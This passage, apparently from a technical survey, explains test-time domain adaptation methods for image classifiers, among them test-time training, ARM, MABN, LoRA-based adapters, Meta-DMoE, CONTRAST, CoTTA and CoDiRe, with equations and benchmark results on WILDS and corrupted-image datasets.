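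In the one-feature example, a mean of 0.8 at a new site had two possible explanations. If every picture is brighter, the best threshold is 0.8, but if the upper class has become more common, it is −0.27. Past sites can show which explanation is more often right. A rule trained on sites that differ only in brightness will move the threshold towards the sample mean, while a rule trained on sites that differ only in class mix will move it the other way. Training also determines how far the threshold moves. If brightness varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best proportional rule moves the threshold by 76% of the mean of 16 inputs. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it moves the threshold by only 11%, because most of the variation in the sample mean is then noise.

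The learned rule can increase the error when a new site differs from the source sites in a way that they did not differ from one another. If the source sites differed only in class mix and the new one is brighter by 0.8, the rule raises the error from 17.2% to about 28%.

### Test-time training and gradient alignment

An older method changes how the developer trains the model but involves no rehearsal. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a network on ordinary classification and a self-supervised auxiliary task at the same time. A program makes the labels for the auxiliary task by rotating each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The network has shared lower layers and a separate branch for each task.

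The rotation loss needs no human labels, so it can also be computed at deployment. For each test image, Sun and colleagues took ten gradient steps on the shared layers to reduce the rotation loss on randomly cropped and flipped copies of that image. They then classified the image and restored the original parameters. In an online version, they took one step per image and kept the changes.

It isn't obvious that a network which has become better at judging rotation should also be better at recognising dogs. Let $\psi$ be the auxiliary loss and $\ell$ the main loss, as before. If no gradient is longer than $G$, and the gradient of $\ell$ changes by at most $b$ times the distance the parameters move, then a step of size $\eta$ on the auxiliary loss gives

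$$\ell(\theta-\eta\nabla\psi)\;\le\;\ell(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell,\nabla\psi\rangle+\tfrac{b}{2}\,\eta^2G^2$$

When the two gradients have a positive inner product, the middle term outweighs the last one for a small enough $\eta$, so the main loss falls. Sun and colleagues prove this for convex losses, using an image's true label to define $\ell$.

A small linear network illustrates the condition. Suppose the shared layers output two features, both equal to 1. The main branch adds them, giving 2 when the right answer is 3. The auxiliary branch outputs the first feature, giving 1 when the right answer is 2. A step that halves the auxiliary error raises the first feature to 1.5, which also halves the main error. Now suppose the auxiliary branch instead outputs the first feature with its sign reversed, giving −1 when the right answer is 0. Halving that error, the same improvement on the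 auxiliary task as before, lowers the first feature to 0.5 and raises the main error from 1 to 1.5.

The condition predicted the results well even though deep networks are not convex. Across 75 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, the correlation between gradient alignment and the reduction in error was 0.93 for the single-image method and 0.89 for the online one. A developer can't check this condition, or Zhou and colleagues' similar one, without labels.

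The choice of auxiliary task therefore matters. On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but left it at 70.2% on airplanes. Sun and colleagues found that most of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation. Others showed a plane in an empty sky, and even a person often couldn't tell which way up the picture was. A patch of lymph-node tissue has no right way up, so predicting rotation looks like a poor choice for Camelyon17.

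Sun and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from the extra training task alone. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set that closely imitates CIFAR-10, the ordinary model had an error rate of 17.4%. Training on both tasks lowered it to 16.7% without any adaptation, and adapting to each image lowered it to 15.9%. Adaptation therefore accounted for only about half of the gain, or 16 more images classified correctly out of 2,000.

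### Episodic training

Training on two tasks together does nothing to make their gradients agree. Episodic training does, by repeating the following steps:

1. Choose a source domain at random.
2. Draw a support set $S$ from it and ignore the labels.
3. In the inner loop, adapt the model: $\theta'=h(S,\theta;\phi)$, where $\phi$ stands for any learned parameters of the adaptation rule itself.
4. Draw a labelled query set $Q$ from the same domain and compute the adapted model's loss on it.
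5. In the outer loop, move $\theta$ and $\phi$ a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, differentiating through the adaptation in step 3.

At deployment, only step 3 is run, using real images from the new domain as the support set. The method comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train models that learn new tasks quickly.

When the inner loop is a single gradient step of size $\alpha$ on a label-free loss $\psi$, the outer loss is approximately

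$$\ell_Q(\theta-\alpha\nabla\psi_S)\;\approx\;\ell_Q(\theta)-\alpha\,\langle\nabla\ell_Q,\nabla\psi_S\rangle$$

Training can lower this quantity by reducing the first term, which makes the model better before it adapts, or by increasing the inner product, which makes the adaptation step more useful. A better score after episodic training may therefore come mostly from the first effect, and separating the two effects requires testing the same model without the adaptation step.

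### Adaptive risk minimisation

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, applied this training to adaptation without labels. Their motivating example is a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a", depending on who wrote it. With two unlabelled characters from the same writer, their adapted model wrongly classified the character as a "2". With 50, which included clearer examples of both characters, it classified the character as an "a".

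They tried three adaptation rules. In ARM-CML, a second network turns each image of the batch into a vector, and the classifier receives the average of these vectors alongside the image it has to classify. ARM-BN re-estimates the normalisation statistics from the batch, as in the methods above, but does so during training as well, with every training batch drawn from one domain. ARM-LL learns its own loss. A small network $f_{\text{loss}}$ converts each image's logits into one number, and the model takes a gradient step to shrink these numbers:

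$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big\|\big(f_{\text{loss}}(x_1),\dots,f_{\text{loss}}(x_K)\big)\big\|_2$$

Nothing about this loss is meaningful at first. The outer loop shapes $f_{\text{loss}}$ until reducing it tends to reduce the classification loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits rotated by up to 130 degrees, treating each angle as a domain. Accuracy at the worst angle was 74.5% for the unadapted model, 88.0% for ARM-CML and 88.9% for ARM-LL. When they trained the ARM-CML network on batches that mixed the angles, its worst-angle accuracy was 63.5%, so each training batch evidently needs to come from a single domain.

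Rehearsal improved accuracy on corrupted images by a small but surprisingly stable margin. In an early version of the work, ARM-BN averaged 80.9% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 79.4% for re-estimating the statistics without rehearsal. After the team restructured its code and retuned all the methods, the figures were 72.4% and 70.9%. Both adaptive methods lost most of their advantage over the unadapted model, but the gap between them was still 1.5 points.

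Results were much less consistent on the natural shifts in WILDS. Here, the middle column of scores is for an ordinary model using statistics from the test batch, so the difference between that column and ARM-BN measures the effect of training in advance to adapt.

| Dataset and metric | Source domains | Unadapted | New statistics only | ARM-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 243 | 31.0 | 13.8 | 23.2 |
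| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 3 | 70.3 | 88.6 | 87.2 |
| RxRx1, accuracy (%) | 33 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 31.2 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy (%) | 55 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 24.6 |
| PovertyMap, lower correlation | 26 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

ARM-BN's largest gain was 17 points, on Camelyon17, but replacing the batch-norm statistics without training in advance did slightly better. The training data came from only three hospitals, which gave the model little to practise adapting on. Training in advance helped more on RxRx1, where new statistics alone lost ten points against the unadapted model and ARM-BN gained slightly. On iWildCam, training in advance recovered about half of the loss from new statistics, but the model still scored well below the unadapted one. On FMoW, ARM-BN also scored below the unadapted model, and most of that loss came from the training in advance. The other two forms of ARM scored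 below the unadapted model there too, with 27.2% and 22.1% accuracy in the worst region, and neither beat it on iWildCam or RxRx1.

### Adapting and judging on the same batch

ARM follows the steps above, except that it uses the same images for its support set and its query set. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately. A labelled support set must be separate from the query set, because the model could otherwise memorise the labels, but ARM adapts without labels. Using one set also matches their tests, in which the model predicts on the same batch it adapts to.

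Wu and colleagues object that such training teaches a model to adapt to one batch instead of to the domain. The objection is strong if the model adapts only once. Suppose an averaged vector reveals which species appear in the batch. During ARM's training, a classifier could safely use it to rule out every other species, because the image it has to classify is always in the batch. But if an ecologist adapts the model on a dozen pictures and then classifies thousands of others, ruling out species this way would cause mistakes, because so few pictures can easily miss species that live in the area.

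It is unclear how much this contributes to ARM's poor results on WILDS. In those tests the model predicted on the same images it adapted to, so the shared batch was not a disadvantage. Later methods that separate the two sets, including Wu and colleagues' own, also changed several other things.

### MABN: one step on the affine parameters

Wu and colleagues' method, MABN, combines the self-supervised branch of test-time training with episodic training, and limits which parts of the model can change. Training has two phases.

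The first phase is ordinary training on the pooled source data for 20 epochs, with the loss $L_{\text{CE}}+0.1\,L_{\text{SSL}}$. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss, and $L_{\text{SSL}}$ is the loss for an auxiliary branch that uses BYOL, a self-supervised task. BYOL makes two altered copies of an image and trains the network to use one copy to predict the features that a slowly updated version of the same network computes for the other.

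In the second phase the weights $w$ and the normalisation statistics stay fixed, and the ten epochs of episodic training change only the affine parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The inner loop takes one step on the support set, without labels:

$$(\tilde\gamma,\tilde\beta)=(\gamma,\beta)-\alpha\,\nabla_{(\gamma,\beta)}L_{\text{SSL}}(S;w,\gamma,\beta)$$

The outer loop then judges the result on a separate labelled query set from the same domain and corrects the starting point:

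$$(\gamma,\beta)\leftarrow(\gamma,\beta)-\delta\,\nabla_{(\gamma,\beta)}\big[L_{\text{CE}}+0.1\,L_{\text{SSL}}\big](Q;w,\tilde\gamma,\tilde\beta)$$

To adapt the model to a new camera, the developer runs the inner step once on 12 random unlabelled pictures from that camera. The developer then discards the auxiliary branch, so the adapted classifier takes no more compute to run than the original.

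Keeping the source statistics avoids the noisy estimates that a dozen pictures give, and it rules out less than it seems to. If a channel's mean and standard deviation go from $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ to $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, then setting

$$\tilde\gamma=\gamma\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t},\qquad \tilde\beta=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mu_s-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

produces the same output as replacing the statistics. In the earlier example of a channel whose mean rises from 2 to 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, that means lowering $\beta$ by $2\gamma$. The affine parameters can thus express the same corrections. The difference is that MABN approaches them by one small step from a trained starting point, so a misleading sample can't move them far.

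Wu and colleagues tested the components one at a time on iWildCam:

| Training | Adapted on the 12 pictures | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | nothing | 68.7 | 31.3 |
| Labels and BYOL | nothing | 70.5 | 33.2 |
| Labels and BYOL | whole normalisation layer | 68.2 | 30.5 |
| Labels and BYOL | affine parameters | 71.1 | 33.9 |
| Episodic, on all parameters | all parameters | 72.0 | 29.4 |
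| Episodic, on affine parameters | nothing | 74.7 | 36.8 |
| Episodic, on affine parameters | affine parameters | 78.4 | 38.3 |

Without episodic training, adaptation raised accuracy by 0.6 points when it changed only the affine parameters and lowered it by 2.3 points when it also changed the statistics. Using more images made little difference, and adaptation sometimes lowered the score. After episodic training, performance rose with the number of images, and even one image was better than none. Restricting the parameters also mattered, because macro F1 fell below that of the simplest model in the table when the whole network took part in episodic training and adaptation.

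The self-supervised task made a large difference here too. Episodic training with rotation instead of BYOL reached 72.8% accuracy and a macro F1 of 33.0, which is better than rotation without episodic training (69.2% and 31.5) but far below BYOL.

### How much comes from seeing the new domain

Accuracy rises by 9.7 points and macro F1 by 7.0 from the first row of the table to the last. The BYOL branch adds 1.8 points of accuracy and episodic training adds 4.2, both before the model receives any pictures from the new camera. The 12 pictures add the remaining 3.7. For macro F1, training adds 5.5 points and the pictures add 1.5. The pictures may improve macro F1 less because a random sample of 12 consists mostly of common classes, while macro F1 gives rare classes the same weight.

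Even the effect of episodic training is hard to isolate, because the second phase also adds ten epochs and samples by camera, whereas the first phase samples from the pooled images. Some of the 4.2 points might come from these changes alone. A comparison with a model trained through the same second phase without the inner step would separate the effects, but Wu and colleagues' ablations don't include one.

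To test whether the 12 pictures convey something about the particular camera, they gave each camera the parameters adapted to a different one. Accuracy fell to 72.4% and macro F1 to 33.3, which were 2.3 and about 3.5 points lower than with no adaptation. The right parameters raised accuracy by 3.7 points and macro F1 by 1.5 over no adaptation. This is good evidence that the adapted parameters are specific to a site. It also suggests that adaptation could make predictions worse if an ecologist's first dozen pictures misrepresent the site.

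On all five WILDS datasets, MABN scored higher than standard training and every form of ARM. It reached 92.4% on Camelyon17, 32.7% on RxRx1, 36.6% in the worst region of FMoW and a correlation of 0.56 on PovertyMap. These comparisons combine the gain from training with the gain from adaptation, and only the iWildCam ablation separates them.

Wu and colleagues also ran Tent on top of MABN, which raised accuracy on iWildCam from 78.4% to 79.7% and macro F1 from 38.3 to 38.9. But Tent updates the model on every batch, so the combination adapts repeatedly rather than only once.

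### Successors that generate or merge adapters

Episodes can train almost any adaptation rule. Zhong and colleagues used them for distillation, Chi and colleagues for prompts that describe a domain, and *MetaTPT* (2025) applies meta-learning to the tuning of text prompts. Two methods from 2026 use them to modify the inside of CLIP's image encoder with low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA. Such an adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

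$$W'=W+BA$$

For a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers, $A$ and $B$ of rank 16 contain 24,576 numbers, about 4% as many.

Reid, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *DA-MergeLoRA*, train a separate adapter on each source domain. A second network takes the average CLIP embedding of the support images and computes the weights for blending the adapters, with separate weights for every column of every matrix. In each training episode, they set the adapter of the domain that serves as the target to zero, because a real new domain has no adapter of its own.

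*Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026) generates adapters instead of storing them. Its network turns each support image into a short code and decodes the code into an adapter, with no gradient step at deployment. To get one adapter for the whole domain, it can average either the codes or the adapters. The results can differ because an adapter is a product. For example, if two images have codes of +1 and −1 and the decoder squares the code, averaging the codes gives an update of 0, while averaging the updates gives 1. Averaging the adapters therefore keeps information about how varied the support set is. This showed no clear benefit on iWildCam, where averaging the codes scored 39.2 and averaging the adapters scored 37.8, a difference within the noise of five training runs.

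Kamakshidasan and colleagues also trained two models that never adapt, which many earlier comparisons lacked. All four rows below use the same mid-sized version of CLIP, ViT-B/16. *Proposal2Adapter* averages the codes first.

| Method | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst region (%) | PovertyMap, lower correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, whole image encoder fine-tuned | 35.2 | 39.4 | 0.52 |
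| Unadapted, one adapter for all sources | 31.8 | 39.5 | 0.52 |
| DA-MergeLoRA | 33.6 | 52.3 | 0.56 |
| Proposal2Adapter | 39.2 | 46.5 | 0.56 |

On FMoW, where ARM failed, both methods clearly beat the unadapted models. On iWildCam, DA-MergeLoRA did worse than plain fine-tuning, and Proposal2Adapter scored 39.2, barely above the 38.3 that MABN reached with an older, weaker network.

Swapping the support sets had a much larger effect than it had in MABN. With pictures from the wrong camera, Proposal2Adapter's macro F1 fell by 22 to 24 points, to around 17. The benefit of adapting is much smaller, at only about four points over the fine-tuned model. The wrong pictures probably do so much harm because the generated adapter has to supply most of the information about camera-trap animals as well as the adjustment to the site. Zero-shot CLIP can hardly do the task, and its weights stay frozen.

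The number of pictures mattered less than where they came from. With four pictures, the macro F1 was 38.2, nearly as good as with sixteen. With one picture, it was 34.0, slightly below the score of the fine-tuned model that never adapts.

### What the developer must have

All of these methods require control of training, so they can't be applied to a finished classifier, as Tent or new normalisation statistics can. Episodic training also needs many labelled source domains, because each domain is in effect one example of a shift. Zhang and colleagues chose problems with tens to hundreds of domains for this reason. On DomainNet, which offers only five source styles at a time, ARM averaged 35.5% accuracy in Wu and colleagues' comparison, below the 40.9% of a conventional unadapted network. MABN reached 45.5% there, so having few domains doesn't always prevent an improvement.

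The clearest measurements come from Kamakshidasan and colleagues, who trained on random subsets of the iWildCam cameras. Macro F1 rose from 26.4 with 53 cameras to 39.2 with 212. Smaller subsets also tend to contain fewer species, so they repeated the test with subsets that included every species in the full training set, and the score still rose from 31.5 to 39.2. The number of images grew with the number of cameras, so the effect isn't due purely to the variety of sites. Each camera also needs enough labelled images for separate support and query sets. With 16 images in each set, 31 of the 243 training cameras had too few.

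The developer must also know which domain each training image came from. If nobody recorded this, an algorithm can try to infer it. Zhang and colleagues trained a generative model to sort the rotated digits into 12 groups and used these groups in place of the true angles. Accuracy at the worst angle was 81.7%, compared with 74.3% for the unadapted model and 88.7% for ARM-CML with the true angles. Rotation is unusually easy to discover, though. Even when records exist, the developer has to choose how to divide the data into domains. For FMoW, defining a domain as a region in a given year worked better than using the year alone.

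A developer with that many labelled domains could also spend them on ordinary training. Kamakshidasan and colleagues added 1,264 further cameras, using labels that the benchmark normally hides, and compared their method with plain fine-tuning on two sizes of CLIP. These are macro F1 scores on iWildCam, with Proposal2Adapter averaging the finished adapters:

| CLIP encoder | Training cameras | Fine-tuned, never adapts | Proposal2Adapter |
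|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 212 | 35.2 | 37.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,476 | 40.4 | 44.4 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 212 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 1,476 | 48.5 | 49.3 |

Adaptation did better in every row, although the two methods used different amounts of computation. With the smaller encoder, its lead grew as the number of cameras increased. With the larger encoder, the lead shrank to less than a point, well within the variation between training runs. Switching to the larger encoder without adaptation improved results more than adapting the smaller one did.

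## Distilling from several source models

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs or features of another, the teacher. It needs no labels because the teacher computes a target for each picture. A gradient step then moves the student towards these targets. This helps only if the targets suit the new domain better than the student's own outputs do.

Models trained on different source domains, often called experts, can act as teachers. Suppose that half the source sites in the one-feature example are dark, with classes centred on −1 and +1, and half are bright, with classes centred on 0 and +2. A model trained on all the sites puts its threshold at 0.5. An expert trained only on the dark sites puts it at 0, and one trained only on the bright sites puts it at 1. These are their error rates at three new sites:

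| New site | Pooled model | Dark expert | Bright expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the bright sites | 8.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Halfway between dark and bright | 2.3% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Like the dark sites, but 90% upper class | 14.3% | 2.3% | 45.0% |

Averaging the two experts' thresholds gives 0.5, the same as the pooled model's, so the experts are useful only if the method can identify which one suits the site. One simple rule is to choose the expert whose training pictures had the mean closest to the site's. This works in the first row. In the second, the experts are equally close and both are worse than the pooled model. In the third, the site's mean of 0.8 is closer to the bright sites' mean of 1 than to the dark sites' mean of 0, so the rule selects the bright expert, which triples the error.

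### Meta-DMoE step by step

In Meta-DMoE, Zhong and colleagues replace such a rule with a learned one. Before deployment, the developer does the following:

1. Group the source domains into clusters. For iWildCam, ten clusters contain 24 or 25 cameras each.
2. Train one expert on each cluster, using its labels in the ordinary way.
3. Train a student network and an aggregator, which combines the experts' features, through episodic training.

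Zhong and colleagues first tried one expert per domain, but training was unstable and sometimes failed to converge. Domains in WILDS vary greatly in size, and some contain no examples of certain classes.

The aggregator is a single transformer layer. For each picture, it receives one feature vector from every expert (ten vectors of 2,048 numbers for iWildCam). Its attention mechanism compares the vectors and updates each one with a weighted mixture of all of them. The aggregator then averages the results into a single vector, which the student's features are trained to match.

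At a new camera, the developer runs 24 unlabelled pictures through the experts, the aggregator $A$ and the student's feature extractor $f$, and takes one gradient step:

$$\theta_e'=\theta_e-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_e}\big\|A\big(M_1(x),\dots,M_N(x);\phi\big)-f(x;\theta_e)\big\|_2$$

Here $M_1,\dots,M_N$ are the experts' feature extractors, $\phi$ are the aggregator's parameters, and $\theta_e$ are the parameters of the student's feature extractor. The student's final layer doesn't change. The developer then discards the experts and the aggregator, and the student classifies the rest of the camera's images.

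During training, the outer loop updates the aggregator and the whole student to reduce the adapted student's classification loss. The aggregator thus learns to produce targets that make the student classify better after one step, whether or not those targets resemble any one expert's features.

### What the experts and the pictures contribute

Zhong and colleagues tested Meta-DMoE on the five WILDS datasets. The last column is for a version without masking, a training measure described below.

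| Dataset and metric | Experts | Images to adapt | Unadapted | Meta-DMoE | Without masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, accuracy (%) | 10 | 24 | 71.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 10 | 24 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 35.1 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 5 | 64 | 70.3 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| RxRx1, accuracy (%) | 3 | 75 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 29.6 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy (%) | 4 | 64 | 32.3 | 35.4 | 36.8 |
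| FMoW, average accuracy (%) | 4 | 64 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| PovertyMap, lower correlation | 3 | 64 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Meta-DMoE's largest gain is on Camelyon17, where it adapts separately to each of the test hospital's ten slides. Most of that gain doesn't require experts, since re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone reached 88.6%. MABN, which trains a single model to adapt instead of using experts, later scored higher than Meta-DMoE on all five datasets.

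The number of pictures had little effect on accuracy. On iWildCam, adapting on two pictures gave 76.5%, against 77.2% with 24. Two pictures give little information about a site, so most of the gain over the unadapted model's 71.6% probably comes from the training. Testing the trained student without the gradient step would show whether it does, but Zhong and colleagues' ablations don't include that test. Macro F1 depended more on the number of pictures, rising from 31.5 with two, barely above the unadapted model, to 33.0 with 16 and 34.0 with 24.

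Accuracy depended heavily on the aggregator. With ten experts, taking the maximum of their features gave 69.2%, a plain average 69.7% and a learned weighted sum 70.7%, all slightly below the unadapted model. The transformer reached 77.2%. Training the aggregator in episodes also helped, as one trained only to classify from the combined features reached 74.8%.

Distilling features worked better than distilling logits, which gave an accuracy of 72.1% and a macro F1 of only 26.4, possibly because an expert trained on 25 cameras gets no examples of many of the 182 species. Its logits rule those species out, but its features may still capture their shape and fur. The comparison is confounded, though, because distilling logits also lets the student's final layer change.

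### Why training masks an expert

Each source domain used in an episode belongs to a cluster on which one of the experts trained. At deployment, no expert has trained on the new domain. Meta-DMoE imitates deployment by masking the matching expert in each episode, multiplying its features by zero. Otherwise the aggregator could learn to recognise the cluster and copy that expert, which would not help with a new camera.

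Tests on new days at familiar cameras suggest that this danger is real. Keeping only the matching expert gave an accuracy of 75.5%, and using all ten experts without masking gave 76.4%, so the other nine added less than one percentage point. Training with masking lowered accuracy at these cameras to 72.9%.

At new cameras in iWildCam, masking raised accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered macro F1 by 1.1. On FMoW, it raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy in the worst region. Rare classes may explain the drop in macro F1 on iWildCam. If a species lives at only one cluster of cameras, only one expert has been trained on it, and masking removes that expert from every episode in which the species appears. But macro F1 varied by 0.6 to 0.9 points between training runs, so the 1.1-point drop could also be chance.

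### Conditions under which the experts fail to help

With two experts instead of ten, trained on the same total amount of data, Meta-DMoE had an accuracy of 70.4% and a macro F1 of 30.6 on iWildCam. Both scores are below the unadapted model's, but by much less than the 2.5 points by which that model's accuracy varied between runs. With five experts, accuracy was 74.1%. Masking may be part of the problem, because with two experts it leaves only one active in each training episode, whereas both are active at deployment. If the aggregator averaged similar features, its targets would be twice as large at deployment as in training. With ten experts, they would be only 11% larger.

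On PACS, which has three source styles in each test, Meta-DMoE raised average accuracy only from 85.5% to 86.9%, and lowered it slightly on photographs. Zhong and colleagues attribute the small gain to a lack of varied training episodes, as PACS has far fewer images than DomainNet and far fewer domains than iWildCam. But DomainNet has only five source styles, and its accuracy rose from 40.9% to 44.2%. PACS also left less room for improvement. Meta-DMoE removed about 10% of the error on PACS and about 6% on DomainNet.

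The method does not detect when a target resembles none of the sources, so the student takes the same step whether or not the experts suit the site. Masking prepares the aggregator for a missing expert, but only within the range of differences between the source clusters.

Using several experts also increases the computation needed for adaptation. Each picture in the support set has to pass through every expert, so ten experts and 24 pictures require 240 forward passes, more than a single model would need to process all 194 pictures from the median iWildCam camera. This happens only once per site, and a small student can then run on the camera itself with little computation. Adding or removing an expert is harder, because the developer has to retrain both the aggregator and the student.

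A hospital might share an expert when it cannot share patient data. Zhong and colleagues simulated this on iWildCam with a small student network, training the experts on 100 "private" cameras and the student and aggregator on the remaining "public" ones. Their method reached 54.7% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for an ordinary model trained only on the public cameras. An ordinary model trained on all the cameras reached 56.7%, so training on the private pictures directly helped more than using experts trained on them.

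### Weighting or merging the source models

A developer can also combine source models without training an aggregator. *CONTRAST* (Ahmed, Niloy and colleagues, 2024) computes one weight $w_j$ for each source model from the current batch and predicts with the weighted average of the models' predicted probabilities. The starting weights favour models whose stored normalisation statistics are closest to those of the batch. Five gradient steps then adjust the weights to lower the entropy of the combined predictions. After that, a method such as Tent updates only the model with the largest weight.

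On OfficeHome, with one style as the target and a source model for each of the other three, CONTRAST had an average error of 37.0%, compared with 39.9% for the best single model adapted with Tent. This is a demanding comparison because identifying the best single model requires labels. Weighting the models equally can give a much higher error, as on photographed house numbers, where the error was 45.5%, against 14.2% for CONTRAST.

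The entropy objective doesn't itself favour a blend. Entropy is a concave function, so the average entropy of the combined predictions satisfies

$$L(w)\ge\sum_j w_jL_j\ge\min_jL_j$$

where $L_j$ is the average entropy of model $j$ alone. For example, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) have entropies of 0.33 and 0.67, and their equal blend has an entropy of 0.56. Full optimisation can therefore always end with all the weight on the most confident model, right or wrong. A useful blend depends on good starting weights and on stopping early. When Ahmed and colleagues based the starting weights on entropy instead of normalisation statistics, the error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 37.1% to 53.6%.

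A few weights are easier to estimate from a small sample than thousands of network parameters, but CONTRAST's experiments used batches of 128. The sampling term in its error bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{N/B}$ for $N$ models and $B$ images, so reducing the batch from 128 images to 16 nearly triples it. A change in class mix can also look like a change in brightness when normalisation statistics are compared, as in the third row of the opening table. Adding a source model requires no retraining, but every model has to stay in use after adaptation.

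Reid and colleagues avoid that drawback by merging source-specific adapters into one set of weights. They compared their method with L2C, a 2025 method by Chi and colleagues that trains a network alongside a frozen CLIP. Their method beat L2C by 11.4 points in the worst region of FMoW but by only 0.2 points in accuracy on iWildCam. Kamakshidasan and colleagues generate a new adapter instead of blending existing ones, and report a macro F1 4.0 points higher than L2C's on iWildCam.

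### When the teacher is a running average of the student

Self-distillation needs no other models. CoTTA, introduced by Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, starts with two copies of the source model. The student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's predicted probabilities $p'$, and the teacher then moves slightly towards the student:

$$L=-\sum_c p'_c\log p_c,\qquad \theta'\leftarrow a\,\theta'+(1-a)\,\theta$$

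The momentum $a$ is close to 1, so the teacher changes slowly and a single bad batch has little effect on it. CoTTA's predictions come from the teacher. When the source model has low confidence, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of the image to get better targets. After each step, it restores a random 1% of the student's weights to their source values.

On a stream of all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, updating only the normalisation statistics gave an error of 20.4%, and Tent without resets gave 20.7%. CoTTA's running-average teacher lowered the error to 18.3%, adding the altered copies lowered it to 17.4%, and adding the restored weights lowered it to 16.2%. CoTTA did much worse on a natural shift. In *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the art images in OfficeHome and ran it on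 the other three styles, where CoTTA cut its accuracy from 62.3% to 48.5%.

With only a dozen pictures, a running average has almost nothing to average. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class $c$ is $p_c-p'_c$. At the start the two networks are identical, so if they process a picture in the same way, the gradient is exactly zero. Something has to make their predictions differ, such as the altered copies. (CoTTA's teacher also helped without these copies on CIFAR-10-C, so something else must have separated the networks there, over a stream of 150,000 images.)

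Even after the student starts to move, the teacher barely moves. With $a=0.999$, it moves 0.1% as far as the student after one step, and about 0.6% as far after twelve equal steps in the same direction, one per picture. An ecologist who then used the teacher would have practically the unadapted model. Using the student would keep the adaptation, but the student's targets would contain only information from the source model and the altered copies.

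Later methods mostly change how fast the teacher moves or which targets it supplies. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, RMT filters out unreliable samples before they affect the teacher. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that a fixed, high momentum suits severe corruption, where the targets are unreliable, but is needlessly slow under mild shifts. It uses the entropy of the teacher's predictions to judge the shift. *DESA-TTA* (2026), a method for object detectors, sets the momentum from the confidence and density of the detected boxes, and pulls the student partway back to its source weights after each update. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) has two teachers. The student follows the faster one to adapt to the current domain, and the final prediction is the sum of the student's output and the slower teacher's.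 With only a dozen images, a faster teacher would make more difference than a slow one, but it would still have no outside source of information.

### Foundation models as teachers

A foundation model such as CLIP, trained on a very broad collection of data, can provide outside information. Chen and colleagues keep CLIP frozen and use it to guide a smaller network trained on the source domain. They tested plain distillation from CLIP against their own method, CoDiRe, on streams of target images. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

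| Benchmark | Smaller network, unadapted | CLIP | Average of the two, no adaptation | Distilled from CLIP | CoDiRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 57.4 | 74.4 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 39.1 | 35.9 | 48.0 | 48.3 | 60.7 |
| OfficeHome | 62.3 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 61.0 | 80.4 |
| PACS | 73.7 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of plain distillation to the "Generalist Trap", their term for CLIP being less accurate under domain shift than a specialised classifier of the same design. This can't be the whole explanation, because distillation made the student worse on OfficeHome, where their CLIP model was 16 points more accurate than the student, and better on ImageNet-C, where CLIP was less accurate. Transferring the teacher's knowledge to the student during a single stream seems to be a separate problem, and a dozen images would give the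 student even less to learn from.

CoDiRe uses a blend of the two models as the teacher. It gives CLIP's output for each image a weight of

$$\lambda=\frac{e^{m_{\text{CLIP}}}}{e^{m_{\text{CLIP}}}+e^{m_{\text{student}}}}$$

where $m$ is a model's highest class probability. Since $m$ lies between 0 and 1, the weight always stays between 27% and 73%. Weights based on entropy did worse, because entropy differs systematically between models with different training, so the more confident model dominates even when it is wrong.

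The student also trains on an entropy loss and on a loss that discourages a lopsided mix of predicted classes. Removing the distillation loss lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.4 on ImageNet-C, so most of CoDiRe's gain comes from its other parts. One of these is CLIP itself, because CoDiRe's final prediction blends CLIP's output with the student's. This means CLIP has to run on every picture, whereas Meta-DMoE discards its teachers. On OfficeHome, averaging the two models' outputs without any adaptation came within half a point of CoDiRe.

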